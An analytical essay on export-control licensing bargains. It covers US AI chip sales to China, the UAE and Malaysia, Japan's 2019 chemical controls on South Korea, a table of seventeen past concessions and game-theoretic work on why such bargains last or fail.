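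The domestic explanation seems more convincing, partly because of who wrote the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, which an agency does not usually say about its own regulation. Earlier in the month, Bessent had challenged Lutnick at a meeting in the White House Situation Room. Still, a rule made for domestic reasons can serve as a bargaining chip, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, nine days after the current truce expires.

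### "Only older"

The day after the summit, a reporter asked Trump whether he was considering easing the restrictions. "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go," he replied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He also said Washington was discussing "a very comprehensive deal with China" but gave no terms, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Bessent said the older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The administration therefore seemed content to leave the H200 policy in place while Nvidia made no use of it. Congress might not be content with that, since it was considering legislation on chip sales in early December.

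Nobody defined "older". The January policy has a fixed limit, which the H200 meets and Blackwell does not. But Nvidia has begun shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so in ordinary speech Blackwell will soon be an older chip too. If Trump wanted to offer Xi something at their next meeting, he could allow sales of Blackwell and still say he had kept his word.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

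Trump justified selling any chips to China by saying that if America refused, "they'll make them themselves". Huang had made a fuller version of this argument for years, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". AI engineers write much of their code for Nvidia's software platform, and moving it to another company's chips is slow and expensive. While Chinese engineers work on Nvidia chips, Huawei has fewer customers and fewer people finding faults in its software. Selling the chips also lets Washington threaten to cut off the supply.

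Opponents of the sales think that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, and that selling them chips helps a rival catch up. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement does not rule out selling older chips, but others object to that too. Gregory Meeks, the leading Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip", citing the AI chip licences as an example.

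Much of this disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei sells every AI chip its factories can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks buyers, it loses an order to each H200, and with it some of the money for its next chip. Chinese companies were short of computing power in 2026, which favours the opponents of sales, at least for now. The shortage is weaker evidence about later years, because the orders Huawei receives today help to pay for future factories.

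Beijing acted as though it believed Huang. It restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. The small batches it let in eased the worst shortages and left most of the demand to Chinese suppliers. This weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent, which holds only if China buys in quantity for years. The American government had made a refusal more likely, first by cutting off the H20 and then by saying on television that it hoped to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

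Those who favour sales can reply that Nvidia lost the Chinese market because of the H20 ban. Nvidia once held 95 percent of that market, by Huang's account, and by 2026 its share had fallen to zero. On this view, steady sales would have kept Chinese engineers on American chips, and the administration resumed them too late. The argument has some support, since Chinese companies were still buying billions of dollars' worth of H20s just before the ban. But China had begun trying to replace foreign chips long before then, and even a steady supply might only have slowed that effort.

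The objection about computing power has also weakened somewhat, because so few chips arrived. It would quickly regain its strength if Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At a TPP of 15,800 each, they have as much processing power as about four million H20s. China's planning agency could approve their entry at any time, but Nvidia, which probably still owns most of them, would also have to agree to sell.

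## Do licensing bargains between partners hold better?

Partners withdraw licensing concessions too. In 2019, during a quarrel over the Second World War, Japan tightened the easy export terms it had given South Korea for 15 years. It restored them in 2023, and they appear to have held since. The United States has widened the access to AI chips that it promised the United Arab Emirates in 2025. But in November 2026 it imposed a new licence requirement on Malaysia, which had signed an agreement a year earlier to follow American export controls.

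### Japan's three chemicals

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to pay 100 million won, then about $88,000, for each of four Koreans who had been forced to work for it during the Second World War. Japan's government said a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. It asked for arbitration, and South Korea refused.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for every South Korean order of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on them; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for folding screens. Until then, one bulk licence had covered repeated shipments for up to three years. Under the new rule, a review could take about 90 days. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its "white list"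 of trusted countries, whose buyers face the lightest checks.

The trade in these materials was worth a few hundred million dollars a year, while South Korea exported more than $120 billion of chips. In the first five months of 2019, South Korean companies bought about 92 percent of their imported photoresist, 94 percent of their imported fluorinated polyimide and 44 percent of their imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan.

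Tokyo denied that it was retaliating for the court judgment. It said that South Korean companies had handled sensitive goods inadequately and that the two governments' export-control officials had not held their regular talks since 2016. But the Japanese trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, had mentioned Seoul's failure to offer a solution to the labour dispute when he explained the decision. South Korea then tightened its export-control law and hired more staff, which addressed the concerns Japan had named. Japan still kept most of the restrictions for almost three more years, until the labour dispute was settled. That delay is hard to explain unless Japan had tied the restrictions to the dispute.

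Japan never cut off supplies completely. It approved a first shipment of photoresist in August 2019 and eased the terms for that material in December. South Korean chip factories kept running throughout.

Seoul responded by removing Japan from its own list of trusted countries, complaining to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and giving notice that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. It suspended that notice in November 2019, hours before the agreement would have lapsed, under strong pressure from Washington, which is allied to both countries. The WTO complaint never produced a ruling. Even a favourable one might have achieved little, because the WTO's appeal body stopped working in December 2019, so Japan could have blocked the result by appealing.

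### The settlement of 2023

President Yoon Suk Yeol ended the dispute by conceding the issue that had caused it. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a South Korean foundation would pay the plaintiffs with money from South Korean companies. Ten days later Yoon met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo. On 23 March Japan restored the old licensing terms for the three materials and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Each country had put the other back on its list of trusted destinations by late July.

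The settlement has survived a change of government that could easily have ended it. Lee Jae-myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, had attacked it fiercely in opposition. That August he told a Japanese newspaper that overturning such agreements was undesirable. Japan's restored terms still appear to be in force, although its ministry could tighten them again as quickly as it did in 2019.

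The labour dispute is less settled than the trade dispute. Some plaintiffs refused the foundation's money at first, and later judgments added more claimants than the foundation could pay. In February 2024 one plaintiff collected 60 million won that the Japanese company Hitachi Zosen had deposited with a South Korean court, the kind of payment Tokyo had tried to prevent.

### How far Korean companies changed suppliers

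South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. The South Korean company Soulbrain had expanded its production of the very pure liquid form by early 2020, and chipmakers did not return to their old suppliers in 2023. Japanese producers permanently lost much of this business, though they had not broken any rules or asked for the export controls.

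Photoresists were much harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93 percent in 2018 to about 80 percent in 2021. Some of the new supply came from a Belgian factory partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. That supply protected buyers from Japanese export licensing but not from dependence on a Japanese firm. For folding screens, Samsung mostly switched from polyimide to very thin glass.

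The South Korean government also tracked 100 important materials, parts and machines. By its count, Japan's share of those imports fell from about 31 to 25 percent in two years. That is a modest change for a campaign with heavy state support, and some of it might have happened anyway. The controls seem to have led buyers to switch from Japanese suppliers quickly where a domestic producer was nearly ready, and slowly elsewhere.

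### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The Gulf bargains began during President Trump's visit in May 2025, when the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under the offer. G42, a state-backed AI company, would keep a fifth, and American companies would get the rest.

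In return, the UAE promised to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to Washington's so that nobody could divert the chips. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. These pledges are hard to check, because they run for years and may include investments the two countries would have made anyway.

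Washington did not license the chips until it was satisfied with the UAE's investment commitments. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* describes months of negotiation before the first approvals in October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained the week before about how long those commitments were taking to settle. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 itself and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) gives the limit as 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which most reports took to mean 35,000 for each company. The department also required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

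The licences covered far fewer chips than planned. Humain had said earlier the same day that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its licence covered about 6 percent of them. G42's licence covered about a third of its share for one year under the May framework.

Deliveries are harder to count. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that a first batch of US AI chips had arrived for the Abu Dhabi campus, as SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reported. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* noted that the UAE had not disclosed which chips they were. The UAE did not publish the quantity either. Microsoft already had American chips in its own data centres in the UAE, and said in late 2025 that it had licences to ship many more.

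The campus's first 200 megawatts would power about 1,430 servers, or roughly 100,000 chips, based on an estimate in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* that a server with 72 GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a directory of large data centres, listed no running computers at the site in mid-2026 and projected that the first two buildings would open in December. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year.

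Saudi Arabia is further behind. Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to install about 27,000 chips in phases, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The existing licence would cover that number. Nobody has published a figure for chips already delivered to Humain.

### The UAE's exemption and its expiry date

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the UAE's government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Other buyers in the country still need one. The approved American companies include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia.

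BIS described the exemption as consistent with the May 2025 framework. It also cited more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States, the UAE's own export controls and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign against Iran. The UAE had therefore offered some things in return that China could not. That may be why Washington expanded its concession to the UAE while restricting other buyers.

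But the exemption for Emirati companies is temporary. The only two on the list are G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and their approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. BIS wrote that the two must become "U.S. companies" by that date or apply again. Washington will have another chance to seek concessions less than nine months after granting the exemption.

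Some American researchers think the United States asked for too little the first time. In Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher*, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said of the administration's chip deals that officials were "not extracting everything they could extract". Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security had repeatedly heard the same complaint from American businesspeople in the Gulf. Both spoke in 2025, before the July 2026 rule and the UAE's help against Iran. Their point still applies to the 2025 licences, though a partner pushed to its limit has less reason to keep the bargain once it finds another supplier.

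Neither the Iran conflict nor Huang's resignation had visibly stopped the projects by mid-November 2026. Nvidia executive Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals should survive the loss of Huang because they rested on agreements between governments. Gulf officials worried more that Washington would become reluctant to approve further exports. Members of Congress were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

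### What Malaysia promised

Malaysia's bargain on export controls was part of a much wider trade agreement, which Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It would also stop its companies from "backfilling", which means selling customers what American firms may no longer sell them, and would cooperate to restrict dealings with organisations on the Entity List.

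These obligations are broad. A country normally decides for itself whether to copy another's controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did over chipmaking equipment. Malaysia accepted American decisions in general, and perhaps future ones too, since it is unclear whether "in force" in the text means at signing or at any later time.

The American promise in return was weak. If Washington decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls. The clause specifies no licences, quantities or deadlines. It is even vaguer than the following month's announcement of American support for South Korean enrichment, which at least specified what South Korea wanted. Malaysia's main reward was a tariff of 19 percent instead of a higher one.

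Some of the cooperation described in the agreement was already Malaysian policy before Malaysia signed. In July 2025 its government started requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, after reports that smugglers were sending them on to China.

### An agreement that never took effect

The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed completing their legal procedures. Malaysia never ratified it, and the tariff bargain behind it soon collapsed. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used did not authorise his tariffs. He ended them by executive order the same day, as White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* explains.

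In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the agreement had ceased to exist and was not just paused, according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). His ministry retracted the statement, and his press secretary then confirmed it again. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither government had given written notice of termination, which the agreement requires 180 days in advance. By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). That promise implies that he did not by then consider the agreement dead.

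The agreement is signed but not in force, and neither side has formally abandoned it. Its export-control clauses do not currently bind Malaysia, but they still influence the negotiations. Washington has replaced some of the lost tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, and in July it put a 10 percent duty on Malaysian goods over forced labour. A second investigation, into excess industrial capacity, could add to this. Johari said in late November that talks would continue into early 2027 and that Malaysia wanted total tariffs no higher than the agreed 19 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). The American side had mentioned 18 to 25 percent.

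### What the November rule means for such a partner

The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia. Malaysia could not call this a breach, because the agreement was not in force and contained no promise to keep chip sales free of licences. If it had been in force, Article 5.2 would arguably have obliged Malaysia to align itself with a rule aimed partly at its own data centres.

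Malaysia's earlier access had depended on a decision not to enforce a licence requirement. According to the July rule on the UAE, American regulations contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but since May 2025 BIS had chosen to enforce it only for certain countries and for companies with Chinese or similar ownership. Malaysia had no firm exemption and had obtained no commitment that the non-enforcement would continue.

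Malaysia's government accepted the change. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that data centres have brought the country nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, and that Johari told operators to comply. He said officials would inform all 117 approved projects once they understood the requirements. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, and that "We cannot simply accuse." Malaysian authorities were by then investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the American smuggling inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

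In Washington's defence, BIS can still approve exports under a licence requirement, and it could reward the cooperation that the agreement mentions by approving Malaysian applications quickly. It may also have had evidence of diversion that it did not share. But the rule did not visibly reward Malaysia for its permits, its investigation or its signature. The UAE, another data-centre hub that had long worried American officials, had won its exemption four months earlier.

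Thailand had a similar experience within a week. In Manila, the day after BIS issued the rule, Trump and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul confirmed a trade agreement in the White House's *Joint Statement on an Agreement Between the United States of America* (2026). The rule took effect two days later with Thailand among the five countries. A government in this position would be wise to ask for a specific licensing commitment before it signs, because a general promise of goodwill did not help Malaysia when the rules changed.

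### What each partner could do about a default

If Japan restored its restrictions tomorrow, South Korea could file another WTO complaint, reconsider military cooperation and, probably most usefully, buy more from other suppliers. Losing Japanese hydrogen fluoride would do much less damage now than in 2019, so Japan would gain less by threatening to withhold it, but Japanese photoresists are still hard to do without. If South Korea let its compensation scheme collapse, Japan could bring back individual licences within days. Both governments also know that the United States would press them to settle.

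The UAE cannot take a dispute to a tribunal, but it can slow its investments and cooperate less against Iran. It could also buy Chinese chips, though Chinese companies were themselves short of computing power in 2026. The United States can withhold new chips, let G42's approval lapse in April or rewrite the July rule without public comment, since BIS issued it that way. It could not easily recover chips already in Abu Dhabi, but if the May 2025 division holds, American companies will own about four-fifths of them and must obey American law wherever their computers are.

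Malaysia's strongest response is not to ratify the agreement. That would deny Washington the binding export-control commitments, lower Malaysian tariffs on American goods, and a promise to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States. But refusing would not bring Malaysia any chips, and it might lead to higher tariffs. If Malaysia ratified the agreement and then broke its promises, Washington could use licences as well as tariffs against it. The agreement allows either side to act under its own law, which favours the United States because it controls the chips.

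Three cases cannot establish a rule about partners. South Korea and the UAE both had more to bargain with than Malaysia, which fits the idea that a concession lasts when the recipient can make the grantor worse off for withdrawing it. But South Korea already had its military ties with Japan in 2019, and they did not stop Japan from acting. The UAE exemption is less than five months old, and the UAE's wartime usefulness to Washington may explain it better than anything in the 2025 framework. Malaysia gained little from a weak promise, and because its agreement never came into force, the case cannot show how long a strong one would have lasted.

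## What separates the concessions that lasted from those that did not?

Five of the seventeen bargains in the table below produced a concession that stayed in force for more than five years. These are the licences for the Kama truck plant, the satellite relief of 1994, the nuclear agreements with China and India, and ZTE's settlement. They differ widely in legal form. The agreement with India has brought no American reactors.

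### The cases side by side

Legal survival is long if the concession stayed in force for more than five years, medium if it lasted three to five, short if it ended within three, and "open" if it is still in force but less than three years old. The delivery column compares what was delivered with what the parties had promised, ordered or licensed. For a concession still in force, the last column gives what would remain if it ended.

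| Concession | Legal form | Return promise | Legal survival | Delivery | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kama truck plant, 1970s | Individual licences | Restraint in general | Long (to 1980) | High | Large: the plant |
| Satellites, 1992 | Sanctions lifted | Follow missile guidelines | Short (17 months) | Some launches | Small |
| Satellites, 1994 | Exemption and waiver | No exports of larger missiles | Long (63 months) | High | Disputed: engineering knowledge |
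| Satellites, 2000 | Waiver, promise to process licences | Publish missile export rules | Short (9 months) | None | Some: China's 2002 rules |
| Reactors for China, usable from 1998 | 123 agreement | Peaceful use, no new projects in Iran | Long | Medium: four reactors, late | Large: China can build the design |
| Reactors for India, 2008 | 123 agreement | Inspections at civil sites | Long | Low for American firms | Large: fuel from other countries |
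| Airliners for Iran, 2016 | Political commitment, licences | Limits on enrichment | Short (under 2.5 years) | Low: 16 of 200 aircraft | Small: the aircraft |
| ZTE, 2018 | Written settlement | Payments, deposit, monitors | Long | High | Large: the company survived |
| Huawei, 2019 | Oral promise, then licences | Farm purchases | Medium | Unclear | Disputed: Huawei's recovery |
| Chemicals for South Korea, 2023 | Ministry's licensing terms | Korean-funded compensation | Medium so far | High | Small: some buyers did not return |
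| Design software and ethane, 2025 | Restrictions withdrawn | Rare-earth licences | Open | High | Unclear: Chinese software funding |
| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | Stay with an end date | China's October controls suspended | Open (to January 2027) | Unclear | Too early |
| H20 chips, 2025 | Assurances, then licences | 15 percent of revenue, perhaps rare earths | Open | Low | Small |
| H200 chips, 2026 | Published rule | 25 percent tariff | Open | Low | Too early |
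| Chips for the UAE, 2026 | Published exemption | Investment, security cooperation | Open (partly to April 2027) | Low so far | Too early |
| Goodwill for Malaysia, 2025 | Agreement never in force | Copy American controls | None | None | None |
| Enrichment for South Korea, 2025 | Joint fact sheet | $350 billion of investment | None | None | None |

Whether a concession remains legally in force is a poor guide to what the other country receives from it. The H200 rule is still in force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping. The Soviet Union kept a working truck factory after its licences ended. The United States formally ended all three short-lived concessions, two because Chinese companies had sold missile technology and one because a new president disliked the deal.

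### Why two governments may refuse a bargain that suits both

Suppose that trade between Countries A and B produces gains worth 100 a year. A gets 60 because it makes a machine that B needs and cannot build. Licensing the technology would raise the total to 110, and B offers A 65 of that in return for the licence. Both would be better off if B kept to this split every year. But after one year B can build the machine itself. It no longer fears losing A's supplies, so it can insist on 60 and leave A with 50.

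Over ten years A would get 600 without the licence, 650 if B kept its word and 515 if B broke it. B would get 450 by keeping its word and 585 by breaking it, so A can expect B to break it. Paying in advance would not solve the problem, because A would end up with only 560 even if B handed over the whole 110 in the first year. So A refuses the licence, and both countries miss a gain.

This is a commitment problem. The standard statement comes from Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, an article of 1995 about a state whose rival is growing stronger. The declining state does better by attacking now than by accepting any offer its rival can make today whenever

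δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ is the rival's chance of winning a war today and p₂ is its chance later. The declining state's cost of war is c, in units where full control of the disputed territory is worth 1 a year. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. If the rival's chance will rise from 0.3 to 0.6, δ is 0.9 and c is 1, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if neither state is aggressive by nature or mistaken about the other.

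Fearon applied the same reasoning to concessions that add to the recipient's power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. He added that the conditions for war here are restrictive, because states need not fight if they can trade land in small pieces that each change the military odds only slightly. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) proved this for a game in which one state makes a new demand in every period. The other state gives way a little at a time, and the two may reach a stable division. But where a little more land brings a large military advantage, one of them may lose almost everything.

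Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates when a state attacks a rising rival, strikes first to gain an advantage, or fights over something that affects future bargaining power. It should therefore apply to technology too, with a refusal to trade in place of war. Westinghouse's contract with China resembles the numerical example, since China learned to build the reactor and then needed less from its supplier. But Westinghouse still signed. A company that badly wants a sale may care less than its government about what the buyer can do twenty years later.

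Most of the failures in the table do not seem to fit Fearon's argument. China broke its 1992 missile promise within months, when a few satellite launches had not made it strong enough to ignore Washington. The Huawei and Iranian licences ended because the American government withdrew them. The argument explains why governments hesitate to license powerful technology better than it explains why they take licences back.

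### Why should a target believe that relief will follow?

A government that faces restrictions has to ask whether they will end if it gives in. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the promise that they will end "coercive assurance". The threat "stop or I'll shoot" also implies "if you stop, I won't". A target who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, however believable the threat.

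Pauly argues that this creates a dilemma for the side making the threat, because steps that make the threat more believable often make the assurance less believable. A president who gathers support in Congress for tough sanctions may later be unable to lift them. Pauly distinguishes this problem, in which the target worries that it will get no relief even if it gives in, from the usual commitment problem, in which the target worries that giving in will weaken it in later disputes.

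He identifies several reasons for such a fear. The coercer may have tied one punishment to several demands, so that meeting one of them brings no relief. Someone else, such as a legislature or an ally, may be able to punish the target anyway. The target may also reveal so much by complying that the coercer demands more. To address these fears, a coercer can attach a separate punishment to each demand, restrain potential spoilers, and show the target what the coercer already knows.

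Pauly tests this on the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The Reagan administration tried to separate its nuclear demands on South Africa from the dispute over apartheid, but Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa's leaders concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring them no economic relief. With Iran, the Obama administration made clear that it was negotiating only over the nuclear programme, and Iran got the nuclear sanctions separated from the others.

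The satellite bargains had the fault Pauly describes. After 1989 the Tiananmen sanctions and the missile sanctions could each block the same satellite, so good conduct on missiles could not guarantee China a launch. ZTE, by contrast, had to meet only one list of conditions, set by the agency that could end its ban.

Separating demands may help more in reaching an agreement than in keeping it. Trump left the Iran deal partly over missiles and Iran's conduct in the region, which Obama's negotiators had set aside. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after American and British assurances, and eight years later American and British air forces helped to overthrow its leader. Pauly's evidence also covers only four countries, although he counts at least 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

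Reputation matters as well. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Pauly reports that in their survey experiments, a record of breaking past bargains could weaken a state's later assurances. If so, each licence that Washington withdraws reduces what it can get in return for the next one.

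### What research on linkage has found

In *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, Smith (1988) associated "linkage" mainly with steady trade that gives rivals a reason to avoid conflict, and used "leverage" to mean a government's use of trade to extract a specific concession. Linkage works best when both sides get the trade they expected, while leverage works best when the target did not expect to lose trade. An embargo is therefore most effective when imposed by a country known for never using one. Smith thought the United States had reached "the worst of all possible worlds" by using embargoes often and without its allies.

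In his game-theoretic model, a firm can export to a foreign market or build a factory there, which an embargo would not affect. Suppose exporting would earn the firm 10 and a foreign factory would earn it 8 after building costs. The firm exports if it trusts its government not to impose an embargo. If it sees a 30 percent chance of an embargo that would eliminate its export earnings, exporting is worth only 7, so it builds abroad and an embargo no longer has any effect. A local rival can also take over the market after an embargo if the profits would cover the cost of its research and factory. An embargo therefore works only if the rival could not recover those costs and the exporter has not already built abroad.

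The model helps to explain lasting effects such as China's search for other suppliers, but it does not cover licences that a government trades for something else. It also assumes that a government cannot control its companies' foreign factories, yet BIS has since stopped even a foreign company, TSMC, from supplying Huawei. In a comment printed with Smith's chapter, the economist L. A. Winters doubted that expectations were the main difference between linkage and leverage. He thought it mattered more whether a government made its demand quietly or openly, since agreeing to an open demand is also humiliating.

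The best statistical evidence concerns military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) covers European alliance negotiations that failed as well as those that succeeded, and uses matching to compare negotiations that were alike in other recorded respects. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement, by 36 percentage points according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. But Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found no positive effect for 1815 to 1859, so the result may depend on the period.

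In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013), Poast also tested whether linked agreements hold. He studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were, and whose allies have strong reasons to abandon them. When alliances with buffer states included trade provisions, allies committed fewer opportunistic violations, and the buffer states avoided invasion and occupation more often, than in other alliances.

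These findings make it plausible that adding trade to a security bargain can strengthen it, but they cannot show that a licence will do the same between rivals. Allies usually want each other to be strong, while a government that licenses dual-use goods to a rival may fear making that rival stronger. Matching also corrects only for differences recorded in the data. Governments may have offered trade mainly to partners they already trusted, and those alliances might have held without the trade.

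Long's *Economic Incentives and International Cooperation* (1991) examines a case closer to licensing, American technology transfer to China from 1978 to 1986. Long judged that such incentives could be a "qualified success", largely because they created better conditions for each side to reach its goals. But this is a single case, and it was a long-term programme between countries that were growing closer.

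### Legal form and legislatures

The table partly supports the expectation that a formal agreement will outlast a remark at a press conference. Both 123 agreements are still in force, while South Korea has received nothing from its fact sheet. But Intel and Qualcomm lost their licences for Huawei even though these were formal, and the satellite relief of 1994, an executive decision, lasted more than five years. Legal form is an even weaker guide to whether a concession is delivered, as India's agreement shows.

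A legislature can protect or wreck a bargain. Congress reviewed both nuclear agreements, and if the United States left them, it would give up pledges that Congress had demanded. Most members of Congress opposed the Iran deal, and a new president then left it without difficulty. The ZTE settlement, however, survived even though members of both parties tried to restore the ban on the company. Congressional approval does not guarantee trade either, as the long wait over China's nuclear agreement showed.

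### Can each side see whether the other complies?

Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, argues that governments rarely offer each other rewards for political concessions partly because they often cannot observe compliance directly. In August 1997 the United States detected a tremor near Russia's Arctic coast and accused Russia of breaking the nuclear test ban. It dropped the charge months later, after outside experts concluded that no nuclear explosion had caused the tremor. When the evidence is this ambiguous, a government can cheat and blame something else, or falsely accuse the other side of cheating.

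Deals are also harder to sustain when the two sides deliver at different times, because one side will at some point have what it wanted and still owe its part. Under the 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea received fuel oil years before it had to admit inspectors to all its nuclear sites. By late 1998 there were signs that it would not keep its side of the agreement.

China's promises of the 1990s fit this explanation. China appears to have kept its promise on nuclear projects in Iran, which outsiders could check more easily than its promises on missiles. ZTE's monitored settlement fits too. The Iran deal is a counterexample, because Trump left it even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Good monitoring can reveal cheating by the country that receives the licences, but it does not stop the country that grants them from changing its mind.

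### Retaliation in kind, and exporters who want the sale

A government may hesitate to withdraw a concession if the other side can retaliate with export controls. China retaliated this way against the Affiliates Rule, and the resulting truce still holds. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that Washington then refrained from imposing new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce.

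South Korea is the counterexample, since its retaliation in 2019 did not make Japan restore the old terms. South Korean materials were probably less important to Japan than Chinese rare earths are to American factories, so the ability to retaliate may matter only when retaliation would do serious harm.

Even strong retaliation may produce only short truces. Drezner argues that a government which expects many more conflicts with a rival will be reluctant to offer it rewards, because they might weaken its own position in the next conflict. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), he modelled sanctions similarly, with both sides weighing future conflicts as well as immediate losses. On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing would prefer concessions that expire, as they did in 2025.

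Exporters can also defend a concession. Satellite makers helped win the 1994 relief, and chipmakers lobbied for licences to supply Huawei. The American Chamber of Commerce in China has asked for a confirmed "commitment to issuing licenses" for Chinese programmes that the United States has long supported. But Boeing's large orders did not save the Iranian licences. The US government can also give itself a financial interest by taking a share of the sales. Treasury Secretary Bessent asked of the 15 percent arrangement, "why not expand it?" (Fortune, 2025). That interest is worth little if the buyer's government blocks the sales, as Beijing mostly has.

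Losses to the licensing government seem to matter more than losses to its exporters. As with ZTE's settlement and China's nuclear agreement, a concession can last because the government would lose leverage or safeguards by ending it. This fits the table better than any of the five explanations, but the Iran deal is an exception. Leaving it put real limits on enrichment at risk, though Trump thought those limits were worth little. The loss that matters is therefore the one the government in office expects, and an election can quickly change that expectation.

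### How far can seventeen cases go?

Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seventeen rows. The rows are not independent, since China is on the other side in ten of them. The United States is the licensing government in all but one row, so the findings about legislatures may not apply to a country such as Japan, where a ministry acted alone. Some explanations also overlap. The two 123 agreements combine formality, congressional review and checks on peaceful use, so they cannot show which feature keeps them in force.

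These cases are also well known, mostly because people quarrelled over them. An understanding about licences that two governments kept quietly for thirty years might leave little trace, so the table may make such bargains look more fragile than they are. The table also omits rejected offers, such as the 1998 proposal to exchange easier satellite launches for Chinese membership of the missile regime. Poast's alliance data include failed negotiations, which let him estimate what a trade offer added. A similar list of licensing talks would be much harder to compile because they are mostly confidential.

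## Which conditions of the older bargains are missing for AI compute?

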